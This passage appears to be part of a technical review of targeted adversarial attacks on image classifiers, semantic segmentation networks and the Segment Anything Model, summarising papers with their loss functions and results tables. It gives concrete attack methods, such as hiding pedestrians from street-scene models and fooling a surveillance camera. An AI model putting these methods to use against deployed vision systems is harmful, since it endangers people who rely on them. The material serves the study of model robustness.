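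2. Return to x and freeze all but m of its input values. Try to follow the same path of scores by changing only those m values.
3. Within one linear piece of the network, this means solving m equations with m unknowns, which is possible unless the equations are degenerate. At the edge of the piece, compute the new equations and continue.
4. At the end of the path, the altered image has exactly the same scores as y but differs from x in only m values.

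The attacker may change the same m values thousands of times, because this measure counts only how many values differ in the end. With Euclidean distance, the small changes could add up to a large one, so the argument fails.

Its other weakness is that the input values can grow without limit. Suppose there are two classes, and raising input a by 1 adds 2 to the first score and 1 to the second, while raising input b by 1 adds 1 to the first and 3 to the second. To lower the first score by 3 and raise the second by 1, the attacker lowers a by 2 and raises b by 1. Now suppose the inputs have similar effects on both scores, so that raising a by 1 adds 2 to each score, and raising b by 1 adds 1 to the first and 1.1 to the second. To change the scores by the same amounts, the attacker has to lower a by 21.5 and raise b by 40. These changes are impossible in an image, because pixel values run from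 0 to 1.

Shamir and colleagues tested the method on a small digit network with one hidden layer. By changing 11 fixed pixels, they turned an image of a 7 into any other digit and matched all ten scores to those of a real example. With 10 pixels they never succeeded. The eleventh lets the search get past a boundary between two linear pieces when both pieces push it back toward that boundary. They could not prove that the search always reaches its target, since it might converge to a point partway along the path.

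Attacks that keep pixels within the valid range seem to need somewhat more changes than the argument suggests. On a different network, Carlini and Wagner changed an average of 16 pixels to reach a random target digit and 33 to reach the hardest one. For ImageNet, the argument suggests changing about 1,000 values. Their attack changed 410 pixels, or up to 1,230 values, for random targets, but 5,200 pixels for the least likely class. The close match for random targets may be a coincidence, because their attack only had to produce the target label, while the argument is about reproducing all 1,000 scores.

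### Concentration of measure

Other theorists explained adversarial examples by concentration of measure, the tendency of nearly all the volume in a high-dimensional space to lie close to any set containing half of it. Shamir and colleagues thought this could explain only untargeted attacks, because an image near the edge of its own region probably borders just one other region. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) extended the theory to attacks that aim for a chosen label.

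Average brightness is a simple example of concentration. A 64-by-64 color image has 12,288 values. If each is a random number between 0 and 1, their average will be within about 0.005 of 0.5 for 95% of such images. If a classifier labels images "bright" when the average is above 0.5 and "dark" otherwise, shifting every value by 0.005, or 1.3 brightness steps, can change the label of nearly any such image. At 400 by 400 pixels, with 480,000 values, a shift of 0.0008 is enough.

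The general theorem applies to any set, whatever its shape, that fills at least half of the cube of all images with n values between 0 and 1. The part of the cube farther than ε from that set has a volume of at most e^(−πε²), regardless of n. Because ε is a Euclidean distance, a larger image spreads the same ε over more values. A change of size ε has a mean squared error (MSE), the average squared change per value, of γ = ε²/n.

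For untargeted attacks, Shafahi and colleagues used this in 2019 to derive a bound, which Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues restate as

- P ≥ 1 − U · e^(−πnγ) / (2π√(nγ))

P is the probability that an image of a given class is already mislabeled or that an attacker can cause it to be mislabeled with an MSE of at most γ. U is the class's highest density, which is 1 if the class is spread evenly over the cube and greater if it is concentrated anywhere. The bound applies only if the classifier assigns the class's label to less than half the cube, which leaves at least half for the wrong labels combined.

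With U = 1 and an MSE of 10⁻⁵ (a typical change of 0.8 brightness steps), the bound guarantees an error for at least 69% of images at 64 by 64 pixels and for practically all images at 400 by 400.

The region with a single target label usually fills much less than half the cube. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues therefore first enlarge the region to include every point within a distance ε₀ of it, with ε₀ large enough that the enlarged region fills at least half the cube. If a region of volume V still filled less than half after this enlargement, the rest of the cube would fill more than half and lie farther than ε₀ from the original region, so by the theorem V could be at most e^(−πε₀²). Any ε₀ above √(ln(1/V)/π) is therefore large enough. The untargeted argument then applies to the enlarged region, and the attacker needs a total distance of ε + ε₀.

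This extra distance is 0.86 for a target that fills a tenth of the cube, 1.48 for a thousandth and 2.10 for a millionth. That is small compared with the distance between two random images, which is about 45 for 64-by-64 images and about 283 for 400-by-400 images.

In terms of MSE, the two distances give

- targeted MSE / untargeted MSE = (1 + √(ln(1/V) / (πnγ)))²

The published theorem uses a looser version, with a factor of 2 in front of the outer square root. If γ is 10⁻⁴ and V is 10⁻³, the ratio falls from 5.5 at 64 by 64 pixels to 1.5 at 400 by 400, and it approaches 1 for larger images.

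However, the ratio approaches 1 only if nγ keeps growing, as it does when γ stays fixed. In the brightness example, the shift needed for any error and the shift needed to reach the brightest thousandth of images shrink at the same rate as the image grows. Both approach zero, but the second stays larger by a constant factor. The theory therefore gives more reason to expect targeted perturbations to be small than to expect them to be nearly as small as untargeted ones.

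### The same pictures at four sizes

In Carlini and Wagner's results, the gap between the perturbation needed for a random label and that needed for the easiest label seems to grow with image size. The perturbation's Euclidean length for a random target is 1.3 times that for the easiest target on MNIST, 1.9 times on CIFAR-10 and 3 times on ImageNet. Image size may not explain the whole increase, because the pictures also differ in other ways and an untargeted attacker on ImageNet can pick the easiest of 999 wrong labels instead of nine.

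Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues separated these effects by shrinking the same pictures to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side. They used three datasets, VegSeed (photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed), Food-30 (30 kinds of food) and ResynthDB (AI-generated pictures that the classifier must match to one of ten image generators). For each dataset and size they trained four architectures, each in one undefended and three defended versions, making 192 networks in all. Their attack is a form of PGD that stops as soon as it succeeds. They report the MSE at which it has succeeded on 90% of images.

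The table gives this figure for untargeted attacks on the undefended networks for two of the datasets, in millionths.

| Dataset and architecture | 64 | 128 | 256 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food-30, MobileNet | 12.5 | 3.01 | 0.945 | 0.449 |
| Food-30, ResNet-50 | 13.5 | 4.86 | 2.08 | 1.72 |
| Food-30, EfficientNet | 11.5 | 4.08 | 1.07 | 0.845 |
| Food-30, CLIP+MLP | 3.99 | 2.01 | 1.11 | 0.612 |
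| ResynthDB, MobileNet | 7.50 | 0.973 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| ResynthDB, ResNet-50 | 6.93 | 1.92 | 0.082 | 0.053 |
| ResynthDB, EfficientNet | 6.36 | 3.52 | 2.27 | 0.758 |
| ResynthDB, CLIP+MLP | 1.29 | 0.515 | 0.127 | 0.049 |

The MSE fell by a factor of 6.5 to 28 on Food-30 and 8 to 130 on ResynthDB from the smallest image size to the largest. CLIP+MLP, which puts a small classifier on top of a pretrained image encoder, is a less direct test than the others because it resizes every image to 224 by 224 pixels before processing it.

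Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues report targeted-attack results only for the most robust network at each size, which was usually adversarially trained. The next table shows the MSE in units of 10⁻⁵, with its ratio to the untargeted MSE in brackets.

| Dataset and goal | 64 | 128 | 256 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed, any wrong label | 66.7 | 10.0 | 7.36 | 4.32 |
| VegSeed, average target | 255 (3.82) | 33.2 (3.32) | 16.0 (2.17) | 9.71 (2.25) |
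| VegSeed, hardest target | 417 (6.25) | 45.0 (4.50) | 21.9 (2.97) | 13.6 (3.15) |
| Food-30, any wrong label | 31.5 | 14.9 | 8.65 | 5.66 |
| Food-30, average target | 112 (3.56) | 47.2 (3.17) | 25.3 (2.92) | 14.9 (2.63) |
| Food-30, hardest target | 172 (5.46) | 74.6 (5.00) | 35.9 (4.15) | 25.0 (4.41) |
| ResynthDB, any wrong label | 7.11 | 3.75 | 0.648 | 0.328 |
| ResynthDB, average target | 24.6 (3.46) | 8.51 (2.27) | 1.63 (2.52) | 1.28 (3.90) |
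| ResynthDB, hardest target | 45.9 (6.46) | 12.8 (3.41) | 2.41 (3.71) | 2.13 (6.48) |

MSE squares each change, so these ratios overstate how much more the attacker must change a typical pixel. On Food-30, an average target required 1.9 times as much change to a typical pixel at the smallest size and 1.6 times as much at the largest.

For average targets, the absolute gap between targeted and untargeted MSE shrank with every increase in image size on all three datasets. On Food-30, it fell almost ninefold from the smallest size to the largest. For the hardest targets, it also shrank, except on ResynthDB, where it rose slightly between 256 and 400 pixels. The relative gap for average targets shrank less consistently. It narrowed steadily on Food-30 and overall on VegSeed, but ended higher than it started on ResynthDB. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that at the largest sizes the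 perturbations are so small that numerical fluctuations distort the ratios.

Part of the change in the ratio on ResynthDB could also come from the change of network. The most robust network there was a MobileNet at the two smallest sizes, an EfficientNet at 256 pixels and CLIP+MLP at 400. The most robust network on VegSeed also changed architecture after the smallest size. On Food-30, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 was the most robust at every size, so the trend there is the easiest to interpret.

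The formula for the ratio suggests another reason. The relative gap closes only if nγ, the untargeted MSE multiplied by the number of input values, grows. From the smallest size to the largest, nγ rose from 3.9 to 27 on Food-30 and from 8.2 to 21 on VegSeed, but only from 0.9 to 1.6 on ResynthDB, where the gap didn't close.

The average over target labels can mislead an attacker who needs one particular label, because some labels require larger perturbations than others. At the largest size, the MSE for the hardest target on Food-30 was still 4.41 times the untargeted figure, a slightly higher ratio than at the previous size. That MSE is itself an average over the images' true classes, so some pairs of true and target class must require a higher one. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also checked every such pair, and report that each became easier with size and that none was out of practical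 reach.

### A trend without a proven cause

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues show that the theory can't explain the trend in these experiments, even though the two agree. The untargeted and targeted bounds are useful only if each class is spread fairly evenly over the cube of possible images, and real classes are not. To measure how concentrated the classes are, they fitted a box around all the images of each class, aligned with the directions in which those images vary most, and wrote its volume as e^(−λn). If a class kept the same share of the cube as image size increased, λ would fall toward zero. Instead, as images went from 32 to 96 pixels a side, the average λ rose from 0.80 to 2.91 on VegSeed, from 0.82 to 2.27 on Food-30 and from 1.28 to 2.70 on ResynthDB.

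These values are rough because the calculation needs more images per class than there are input values, so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues had to create most of the images by rotating, cropping and filtering the originals. But the volumes are so small that precision hardly matters. With 3,072 input values, a λ of 0.80 means the box takes up about 10⁻¹⁰⁶⁷ of the cube.

A class packed into so little space has a very high density U, so the untargeted bound gives no guarantee until γ reaches about λ/π. For a λ of 0.80, this is an MSE of 0.25, or a typical change of half the full brightness range. The untargeted attacks in the experiments succeeded with an MSE below 0.001.

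The targeted theorem has the same problem and also assumes that every target region keeps at least some fixed share of the cube as images grow. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider this reasonable because an accurate classifier must give each class a substantial region. Their own measurements weaken that argument, since a classifier could be accurate on real images while giving a class hardly any of the cube. If a target region shrank as fast as the classes do, the extra MSE would stay near λ/π instead of vanishing. Accuracy alone doesn't guarantee that decision regions are much larger than the classes inside them, though they may well be.

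Pal, Sulam and Vidal proved in 2023 that a robust classifier exists if each class is packed tightly enough and the classes lie far enough apart, but Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider the separation generally intractable to check for real images. They also leave open whether the trend comes from high-dimensional geometry, the structure of the data or the networks.

The number of pixels doesn't seem to be the whole cause. A classifier could shrink every 256-by-256 image to 64 by 64, by averaging blocks of 16 pixels, and then run the 64-by-64 network. To change a block's average by some amount, the attacker would have to change its pixels by that amount on average, so the larger image would require the same MSE as the small one and be no easier to attack. The networks in the experiments did become easier to attack with larger images, so they presumably respond to fine detail that such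 averaging would remove.

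## Can the label of every pixel be dictated?

A semantic segmentation model classifies every pixel separately, so a targeted attack on it aims for a whole map of labels. For a street photograph of 1,024 by 512 pixels, with 19 labels to choose from for each pixel, the number of possible maps has about 670,000 digits. Four papers from 2017, two of them by the same team, describe attacks on such models. Their results suggest that an attacker with full access to the model can choose most of the map, but not every pixel.

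### Deleting people from a street

In *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Image Segmentation* (2017), Fischer, Kumar and colleagues made a network miss the pedestrians in Cityscapes, a collection of urban street photographs. They built the target map from the network's output on the clean image, giving each "person" pixel the label of the nearest non-person pixel and leaving all other labels unchanged. A pedestrian's head might be relabeled as building, for example, and the feet as pavement. They then altered the image in repeated gradient-sign steps to move the network's output toward this map, as in the attack on the least likely class, but with a target for each pixel.

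At a budget of about 10/255, slightly above the common 8/255, more than 85% of the person pixels changed to another class and more than 97% of the other pixels kept their label. Fischer and colleagues also applied the perturbation only to the pixels that showed people. Most of those pixels still changed class, so the part of the perturbation that covers a pedestrian seems to be mainly responsible for hiding that pedestrian.

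### One perturbation for every photograph

Metzen, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation*, took on a harder task. They looked for a universal perturbation, a single pattern that works on any photograph. At each of 60 steps, they averaged the gradient over all their training images, moved every value in the pattern by one brightness step, and clipped the result to the budget. They then tested the pattern on 500 other Cityscapes photographs, with two kinds of target:

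- **A fixed scene.** The network should return the same map for every photograph. Metzen and colleagues used the labels of one street scene in Mönchengladbach. With a fixed surveillance camera, a burglar could use such an attack to make the model keep reporting an empty scene.
- **A deletion.** The network should lose all pedestrians and otherwise return its usual map. The target fills the gaps from the nearest other label, as in Fischer and colleagues' attack, so it is different for every photograph.

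Pedestrians take up few pixels, so Metzen and colleagues gave those pixels extra weight in the summed loss. Apart from a constant factor, their loss is

- ω · (loss summed over pedestrian pixels) + (1 − ω) · (loss summed over all other pixels)

At ω = 0.9999, one pedestrian pixel counts as much as 9,999 others. The table shows the weight's effect at a perturbation budget of 10/255.

| Weight ω | Unweighted | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.9999 |
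|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian pixels hidden | 41% | 70% | 83% | 88% | 92% |
| Other pixels unchanged | 96% | 94% | 91% | 89% | 86% |

The unweighted attack probably got the largest share of the whole map right, but it left most of the pedestrians in place. For their main results, Metzen and colleagues used the largest weight. They also set a pixel's loss to zero once the network gave the target label a probability above 0.75, so that pixels already right wouldn't interfere with changing those still wrong.

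The next table compares the two targets on the test photographs, with the budget in brightness steps.

| Budget | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed scene: pixels with the target label | 60.9% | 80.3% | 91.0% | 96.3% |
| Deletion: pedestrian pixels hidden | 34% | 81% | 92% | 93% |
| Deletion: other pixels unchanged | 94% | 85% | 86% | 87% |

At a budget of 10, the attack that replaced the whole scene with a fixed one gave 91% of pixels their target labels. The attack that deleted only pedestrians changed 14% of the labels it should have left alone, although deletion sounds like the easier task. If pedestrians covered 1% of a photograph, the deletion attack would hide about 4,800 of their pixels and change the labels of about 73,000 others. A hidden pixel may not have the label the attacker assigned to it, because Metzen and colleagues count any label other than "person" as a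 success. They concede that the resulting maps look patchy and would probably raise suspicion on closer inspection.

A fixed target scene has an advantage over deleting pedestrians when the attacker must use one pattern for every photograph, because the pattern can contain the scene. Metzen and colleagues could recognize the target's structure in the pattern, which had mostly horizontal and vertical edges where the target has buildings and fences. When they gave the network only the pattern, it returned a map much like the target. A deletion pattern can't contain its target because the pedestrians stand in different places in each photograph.

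When Metzen and colleagues computed a separate perturbation for each photograph, the attack hid the pedestrians and kept the background almost perfectly. Most of the damage to the background therefore comes from using one pattern for every photograph, not from hiding the pedestrians. More training photographs probably wouldn't prevent it, since even on the training photographs, the pattern with a budget of 10 hid every pedestrian pixel but changed the labels of 13% of the other pixels.

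### How much of the scene was already there

Street scenes resemble each other, although Metzen and colleagues say that their target scene has nothing in common with the photographs. In *Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation*, Maag, Resner and Fischer (2024) ran several attacks meant to make the model output the label map of a street in Aachen. Only about half of the pixels ended up with a wrong label, which they suggest is because the true map and the target often agree, for example on where the road and the buildings are.

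If half of the pixels in Metzen and colleagues' test also matched the target before the attack, the 60.9% success rate at a budget of 2 could mean that the attack changed only 22% of the pixels it had to change. The 91.0% at a budget of 10 would mean at least 82%, and the 96.3% at a budget of 20 at least 93%. These are rough estimates because the two studies used different target scenes, but they suggest that the smallest budget gave the attacker little control.

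The pattern for the fixed scene also disrupted a different network without forcing it to produce the chosen map. Metzen and colleagues added the pattern to photographs and gave them to PSPNet, another segmentation network. Its IoU with the correct labels fell from 0.758 to 0.088, but its IoU with the target was only 0.095. On CamVid, another collection of street photographs, the original network still gave 78% of pixels the target label.

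### Networks that generate perturbations

Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2018), in *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, trained a separate network, called a generator, to produce the perturbation. During training, the generator's output goes through the attacked model, and the gradient of the attack's loss is used to adjust the generator's weights. After training, the attacker no longer needs gradients. A generator that takes a photograph as input produced a perturbation for it in one pass, in 133 or 336 milliseconds depending on the generator's design.

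They used the same type of network and the same target scene as Metzen and colleagues, so the success rates are directly comparable.

| Budget | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pattern for all photographs, Metzen and colleagues | 80.3% | 91.0% | 96.3% |
| One pattern for all photographs, Poursaeed and colleagues | 79.5% | 92.1% | 97.2% |
| One pattern per photograph, Poursaeed and colleagues | 87.0% | 96.3% | 98.2% |

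At a budget of 10, fitting the pattern to the photograph cut the share of pixels without the attacker's chosen label from 7.9% to 3.7%, which is still about 19,000 pixels in each map.

Poursaeed and colleagues also trained generators for untargeted attacks. With a separate pattern for each photograph, these attacks reduced the network's mIoU with the correct labels to 0.069 at a budget of 5 and 0.021 at a budget of 10. The targeted and untargeted results use different scales, so they don't show exactly how much harder it is to force a chosen map than to make the labels wrong. At a budget of 10, though, both attacks almost fully succeeded, while at a budget of 5 the targeted attack still failed on 13% of pixels.

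### When a pixel counts as finished

In *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017) also gave pixels specific wrong labels. Their method, Dense Adversary Generation, sets the targets by randomly shuffling the class names for each image. All dog pixels might get the target "train", for example, and all person pixels "sofa". At each step, the method lowers the scores of the correct labels and raises the scores of the target labels, but only at pixels that the network still labels correctly. It therefore ignores a dog pixel while the network labels it "cat", even though its target was "train".

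This explains why surveys disagree about the method. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) calls it targeted, while *Adversarial Examples* (2017) calls it non-targeted. The attacker supplies a target label for each pixel, but the attack stops once every pixel is mislabeled, whether or not the labels match the targets. Xie and colleagues also measured it as an untargeted attack. On PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs with 21 classes including the background, it reduced one network's mIoU with the correct labels from 0.655 to 0.041. Their evidence that it can control the output is two example pictures. Even if the attack worked perfectly with shuffled class names, every outline would stay where it was, so the network might label a dog-shaped region as a train.

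Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve (2019), in *Impact of Adversarial Examples on Deep Learning Models for Biomedical Image Segmentation*, changed the rule so that a pixel drops out only while it has the label the attacker wants. They attacked two networks that mark a single region in medical images, either the optic disc in the eye or a lesion on the skin. Each target was the mask of another, randomly chosen image in the same dataset, so its shape was medically plausible. The table gives averages over 1,000 attacks.

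| Version of the attack | Optic disc: IoU with target | Optic disc: pixels correct | Skin lesion: IoU with target | Skin lesion: pixels correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pixels contribute | 0.47 | 94% | 0.43 | 88% |
| Only pixels without the target label contribute | 0.94 | 99% | 0.89 | 98% |
| The same, with a step size that grows with the overlap | 0.97 | 99% | 0.89 | 98% |

The new rule doubled the overlap with the target. The first version kept optimizing pixels that already had the target label. Ozbulak and colleagues' third version takes larger steps near the end because few pixels still have the wrong label.

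The attack in the first row of the table gets 94% of the pixels right, but its IoU with the target is only 0.47 because most of the image is background in both masks. The street-scene results could have the same problem, since Metzen and colleagues and Poursaeed and colleagues measured success on the fixed scene as the share of correct pixels. A map that matches 91% or even 96% of the target scene could be missing a small object, such as a distant pedestrian.

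Ozbulak and colleagues minimized the perturbation's Euclidean length instead of limiting the change to each value. The largest change to any value averaged 0.17 of the brightness range on the eye images and 0.16 on the skin images, or 43 and 41 brightness steps, about five times the common budget of 8. Most values changed much less, and the researchers describe the perturbations as mostly invisible. Their results don't show that an attacker could produce these masks within the budget of 8.

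*Multiclass ASMA vs Targeted PGD Attack in Image Segmentation* (Vo, Xie and Patel, 2022) extended the attack to 21 classes and compared it with ordinary targeted PGD on a small batch of photographs. In the paper's pictures, PGD produced recognizable versions of the target, including the outlines of an airplane and three people, but the extended attack did not. PGD used cross-entropy, which already reduces a pixel's influence as the pixel approaches its target, so the special rule may have been less necessary for PGD.

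However, the comparison is weak evidence against the adaptive method. On one network, its perturbation was nearly 700 times as long as PGD's, which suggests badly chosen settings. Vo and colleagues also compared the attacked masks with the original masks instead of the target, so their IoU figures measure only how well each attack removed the original labels. Those figures were about 0.15 for PGD and 0.37 to 0.42 for the adaptive method.

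### Adding and moving people

An attacker may also want to add something to a scene. Chen, Wang and Crandall (2022), in *Semantically Stealthy Adversarial Attacks against Segmentation Models*, trained generators to remove people, add fake ones, or remove the real people and add fake ones elsewhere. To remove people, they replaced "person" with the network's second most likely label at each pixel, which is faster than searching for the nearest neighbour. They took the shapes of the fake people from an outside source. The perturbation budget was 10/255.

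The table gives two scores for each attack, first the share of targeted pixels that changed as planned and then the share of other pixels that kept their label.

| Photographs | Removing people | Adding people | Moving people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 74.7% / 91.4% | 91.3% / 92.8% | 67.7% / 88.7% |
| BDD100K | 66.6% / 97.1% | 68.7% / 92.5% | 66.5% / 90.6% |
| Mapillary | 68.4% / 96.4% | 78.7% / 88.6% | 56.1% / 85.4% |

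On all three collections, the attack changed more of the targeted pixels as planned when it added people than when it removed them. Chen and colleagues suggest that the attack can ignore the surroundings when it adds someone. A fake person also needs only one label, while removing a person requires different labels in different places, such as car, building and road.

On two of the collections, though, adding people changed the labels of more of the other pixels than removing people did. On Mapillary, additions changed 11.4% of them and removals 3.6%. Chen and colleagues think the network has trouble keeping its usual labels around a person who doesn't fit the scene. On Cityscapes, additions changed slightly fewer of the other labels than removals did.

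Attacks that moved people scored lowest on both measures in every collection, though only barely on BDD100K. The errors were uneven across the map. Chen and colleagues' pictures show remnants of the real people at their original positions, even where fake people have appeared at the new ones.

The removal rates in the table are low more because the generator was small than because the model is robust. That generator was 4% of the size of the model it attacked. A generator about twice the model's size removed 96% to 98% of the targeted pixels, though those figures don't count damage to other pixels.

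### Newer networks

Most of these results come from FCN-8s, a fully convolutional network and one of the first deep networks for semantic segmentation. Chen and colleagues also used a larger generator to attack two versions of DeepLabv3+, a later convolutional network. When they trained the generator on the version they attacked, overall success on the two versions was 84% and 90% for removing people, 87% and 97% for adding them, and 81% and 85% for moving them, which was again the hardest task.

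Maag and colleagues tested five networks, including the transformers SETR and SegFormer. Their attacks included Metzen and colleagues' two objectives as well as PGD and Dense Adversary Generation aimed at a fixed scene. The transformers often kept more correct labels than the convolutional networks, and SegFormer tended to keep more than SETR.

These results don't show how well an attacker can control a transformer's output, because Maag and colleagues counted the pixels that were wrong, not the pixels that matched the target. If the target and the true scene have the same label at half of the pixels, an attack that produces the target exactly makes the other half wrong, and it gets the same score as an attack that gives half of the pixels random wrong labels.

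Their pictures and uncertainty measurements are more informative about control, at least for DeepLabv3+. Dense Adversary Generation made the model return most of the target scene, but with high uncertainty in some areas, probably because the method stops optimizing for a pixel soon after its label changes. PGD and the fixed-scene attack by Metzen and colleagues produced large areas of the target with little uncertainty.

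### Plausible maps and arbitrary shapes

The target in almost all of these attacks was a map that the network might return for some real photograph. The fixed scenes were real streets, the medical masks came from other images in the dataset, and the deletions filled each gap with a label from the surroundings or one to which the network already gave a high probability. Such targets suit an attacker who wants to avoid suspicion, but they may also be easier to reach, because the network was trained on similar maps.

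In *Houdini*, Cisse, Neverova and colleagues (2017) altered a photograph, without visibly changing it, so that a segmentation network returned a map in the shape of a Minion, a cartoon character. They present this as evidence that an attacker can obtain an arbitrary segmentation, but one example can't establish that.

Their method addresses a problem with using IoU as an attack's loss. IoU changes in jumps when pixels change labels, so it gives the attacker no useful gradient. For a targeted attack, the Houdini loss is

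- P(s_target − s_output < γ) · d(output, target)

Here s_target and s_output are the network's scores for the target map and for the map it currently returns, γ is drawn from a standard normal distribution, and d is the measure the attacker cares about, such as 1 − IoU. The gradient comes from the probability, which changes smoothly with the scores. Lowering the loss raises the target's score and lowers the current output's score. The factor d makes the gradient larger when the current map is far from the target.

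Cisse and colleagues also attacked a network that locates a person's joints in a photograph. Making the network place half of the joints at chosen positions took a perturbation about 1.3 times as large as making it misplace half of them. When each attack ran until it stopped improving or reached 300 steps, the targeted perturbation was about 1.6 times as large. As with image labels, forcing a chosen output took a larger perturbation than causing an error, but not many times larger.

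## Can a model that segments on request be made to draw a chosen mask?

Unlike a semantic segmentation model, the Segment Anything Model (SAM) produces masks without class names, so an attacker can choose only a mask's shape and position, which the user's prompt normally determines. Researchers with full access to SAM have made it return masks taken from other photographs, with fairly high overlap with the target masks in one test. The evidence for arbitrary shapes is limited to a handful of pictures, and the attacks on SAM2 and SAM3 described below are designed only to disrupt or erase masks.

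### From a click to a mask

SAM has three parts, as Zheng and colleagues describe. The image encoder, a vision transformer, turns the picture into numbers, called features, that represent its content. The prompt encoder does the same for the user's click or box. The mask decoder combines both sets of features and gives every pixel its logit, which is positive inside the mask.

The image encoder doesn't take the prompt as input, so it computes the same features for an image wherever the user clicks. An attacker can therefore target either those features or the decoder's output, which depends on the click.

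### Erasing the mask

Zhang and colleagues took the first route in *Attack-SAM*, computing a perturbation for one picture and one known click. To erase the mask, they push its logits toward −10, which leaves some margin below zero. Their loss, ClipMSE, averages the following over all pixels, where y is a pixel's logit:

- (max(y, −10) + 10)²

A pixel at 8 adds 18², or 324, to the loss, one at −3 adds 49, and one at −15 adds nothing. Ordinary squared error, (y + 10)², would give the last pixel a loss of 25 and pull it back up toward −10, which doesn't help the attacker.

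The table shows the mIoU between the masks before and after the attack, at a budget of 8/255.

| Attack | Squared error | ClipMSE |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 0.4868 | 0.4807 |
| Ten steps | 0.1639 | 0.0487 |

Clipping made almost no difference to the one-step attack, which rarely pushes an object's pixels below −10. In the ten-step attack, clipping reduced the remaining overlap by 70%.

These figures assume that the attacker knows where the user will click. When Zhang and colleagues computed the perturbation for one click and tested it with another, the mIoU was 0.4234. Using 100 clicks in the computation lowered it to 0.1247, and 400 lowered it to 0.0971. According to them, this is because SAM draws its mask around the clicked point, so a perturbation computed for one click mainly affects the area around it.

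### From erasing to drawing

Replacing −10 with a positive threshold P makes the mask grow instead. The loss at each pixel becomes (min(y, P) − P)². In Zhang and colleagues' example, one click returned a mask covering the whole picture. Like erasing the mask, growing it pushes every pixel in the same direction.

Zhang and colleagues also tried several targets that require raising some pixels and lowering others:

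- a copy of the existing mask in a second place, or the same mask moved there
- a mirror image of the mask, either added to the original or replacing it
- a circle or a square at a random position, in a photograph where the click was on a dog
- the mask that SAM returns for a different click on the same picture
- the mask of an object in another picture, such as the outline of a cow in a photograph of a dog

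They found it harder to move a mask than to duplicate it, because moving also requires removing the original. Suppose the mask covers 1,000 pixels and the new position doesn't overlap the old one. Both attacks have to turn on 1,000 pixels, but moving the mask also means turning off the original 1,000, which surround the click, where SAM would normally draw its mask. If the attack adds the new mask but fails to remove the old one, the result has an IoU of only 0.5 with the target. Chen and colleagues' attacks on street scenes also did worst at moving people.

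One of Zhang and colleagues' examples shows the same difficulty. The click was on a dog, and the target mask, which came from another click, included a person's legs. The attack produced a mask that included the legs but still covered part of the dog.

The choice of thresholds might contribute to such remnants. Zheng and colleagues, who say they follow *Attack-SAM* for these values, aim for a logit of 40 inside the target mask and −10 outside it. A background pixel that starts at −10 and should join the mask is 50 away from its target logit. A dog pixel that starts at, say, 10 and should leave the mask is only 20 away, so under squared error it has two-fifths as much influence on the first step as the background pixel.

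### How much the pictures prove

Zhang and colleagues conclude that an attacker can make SAM generate "any desired mask". Their evidence is a small set of pictures. The circle and the square appear in a single photograph, and two examples illustrate each kind of borrowed mask. They write that the attack works properly in most cases, but report no success rate or IoU with the target. They acknowledge that small stray regions sometimes appear outside the target and that they tried only a limited range of target masks.

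The pictures show that SAM's masks don't have to follow the edges in a photograph. No edge in the dog photograph outlines the circle, and a duplicated mask has two separate parts, which SAM would probably not return for an ordinary click on one object. This goes further than most attacks on semantic segmentation, which targeted maps that the network might plausibly return for a real scene. But circles and squares are simple, compact shapes, and SAM already produces masks shaped like animals. To support the claim of "any desired mask", someone would have to test many shapes of varying complexity, at varying distances from the click, and measure how closely the results match the targets.

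### Borrowing masks from another photograph

Zheng and colleagues tested one kind of target. Their attacker chooses a second photograph and tries to perturb the first so that, for any click, SAM returns the mask it would return for a click at the same position in the second. They tested this on 100 images from SA-1B, the dataset used to train SAM, at a budget of 8/255, and reported the mIoU with the target masks in percent.

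Their first method extends *Attack-SAM* to many clicks at once:

- minimize Σ ‖SAM(k, x + δ) − T_k‖², summed over the training clicks k

Here δ is the perturbation and T_k is the target for click k, which is 40 at each pixel in the target photograph's mask and −10 elsewhere. With 100 training clicks, the mIoU was 57.57% for those clicks and 47.03% for 64 other clicks.

Adding training clicks improved the result for unseen clicks but worsened it for the training clicks, because different clicks require different changes to the same picture. An attacker who knows the exact click can therefore do better than 57.57%. One who doesn't probably can't reach that figure with this method, because the results for training and unseen clicks would meet with unlimited training clicks, and the result for training clicks was still falling.

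The second method ignores the decoder and matches the encoder's features, E, to those of the target photograph:

- minimize ‖E(x + δ) − E(x_target)‖²

This raised the mIoU to 75.71%, even though the attack used no clicks. Two other measures of feature distance gave 74.52% and 75.48%, so the choice of measure hardly matters. If the features matched exactly, the decoder would return the target photograph's mask for every prompt, including boxes. The attack therefore has a single objective and doesn't have to balance 100 separate clicks.

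In this attack, the attacker chooses a target photograph rather than a shape, and the user's click then selects one of the photograph's masks. That mask normally includes the clicked point, so the attack avoids the difficulty of moving a mask away from the click. An attacker who wanted a circle could perhaps use a picture of a circle as the target, but Zheng and colleagues don't report testing this.

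### Larger versions of SAM

Zheng and colleagues computed their perturbations on SAM-B, the smallest of SAM's three sizes, and then tested them on SAM-L and SAM-H, which have larger image encoders. The table shows the mIoU with the target masks.

| Attack computed on SAM-B | SAM-L | SAM-H |
|---|---|---|
| Feature matching | 26.36% | 22.78% |
| With a term for stronger features | 30.92% | 26.58% |
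| With that term and smoothed gradients | 33.53% | 30.16% |

The extra term addresses a weakness in the perturbed images. When a perturbed image was added to an unrelated one and the sum was passed through the encoder, the unrelated image increasingly determined the features as the attack went on. The term rewards perturbations whose features remain dominant in such a mixture. The attack takes the second image from random patches of the original, so it needs no other photographs.

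Even with the extra term, the mIoU was less than half of what the attack achieved on SAM-B, although all three models have the same design apart from the encoder. A larger perturbation budget helped:

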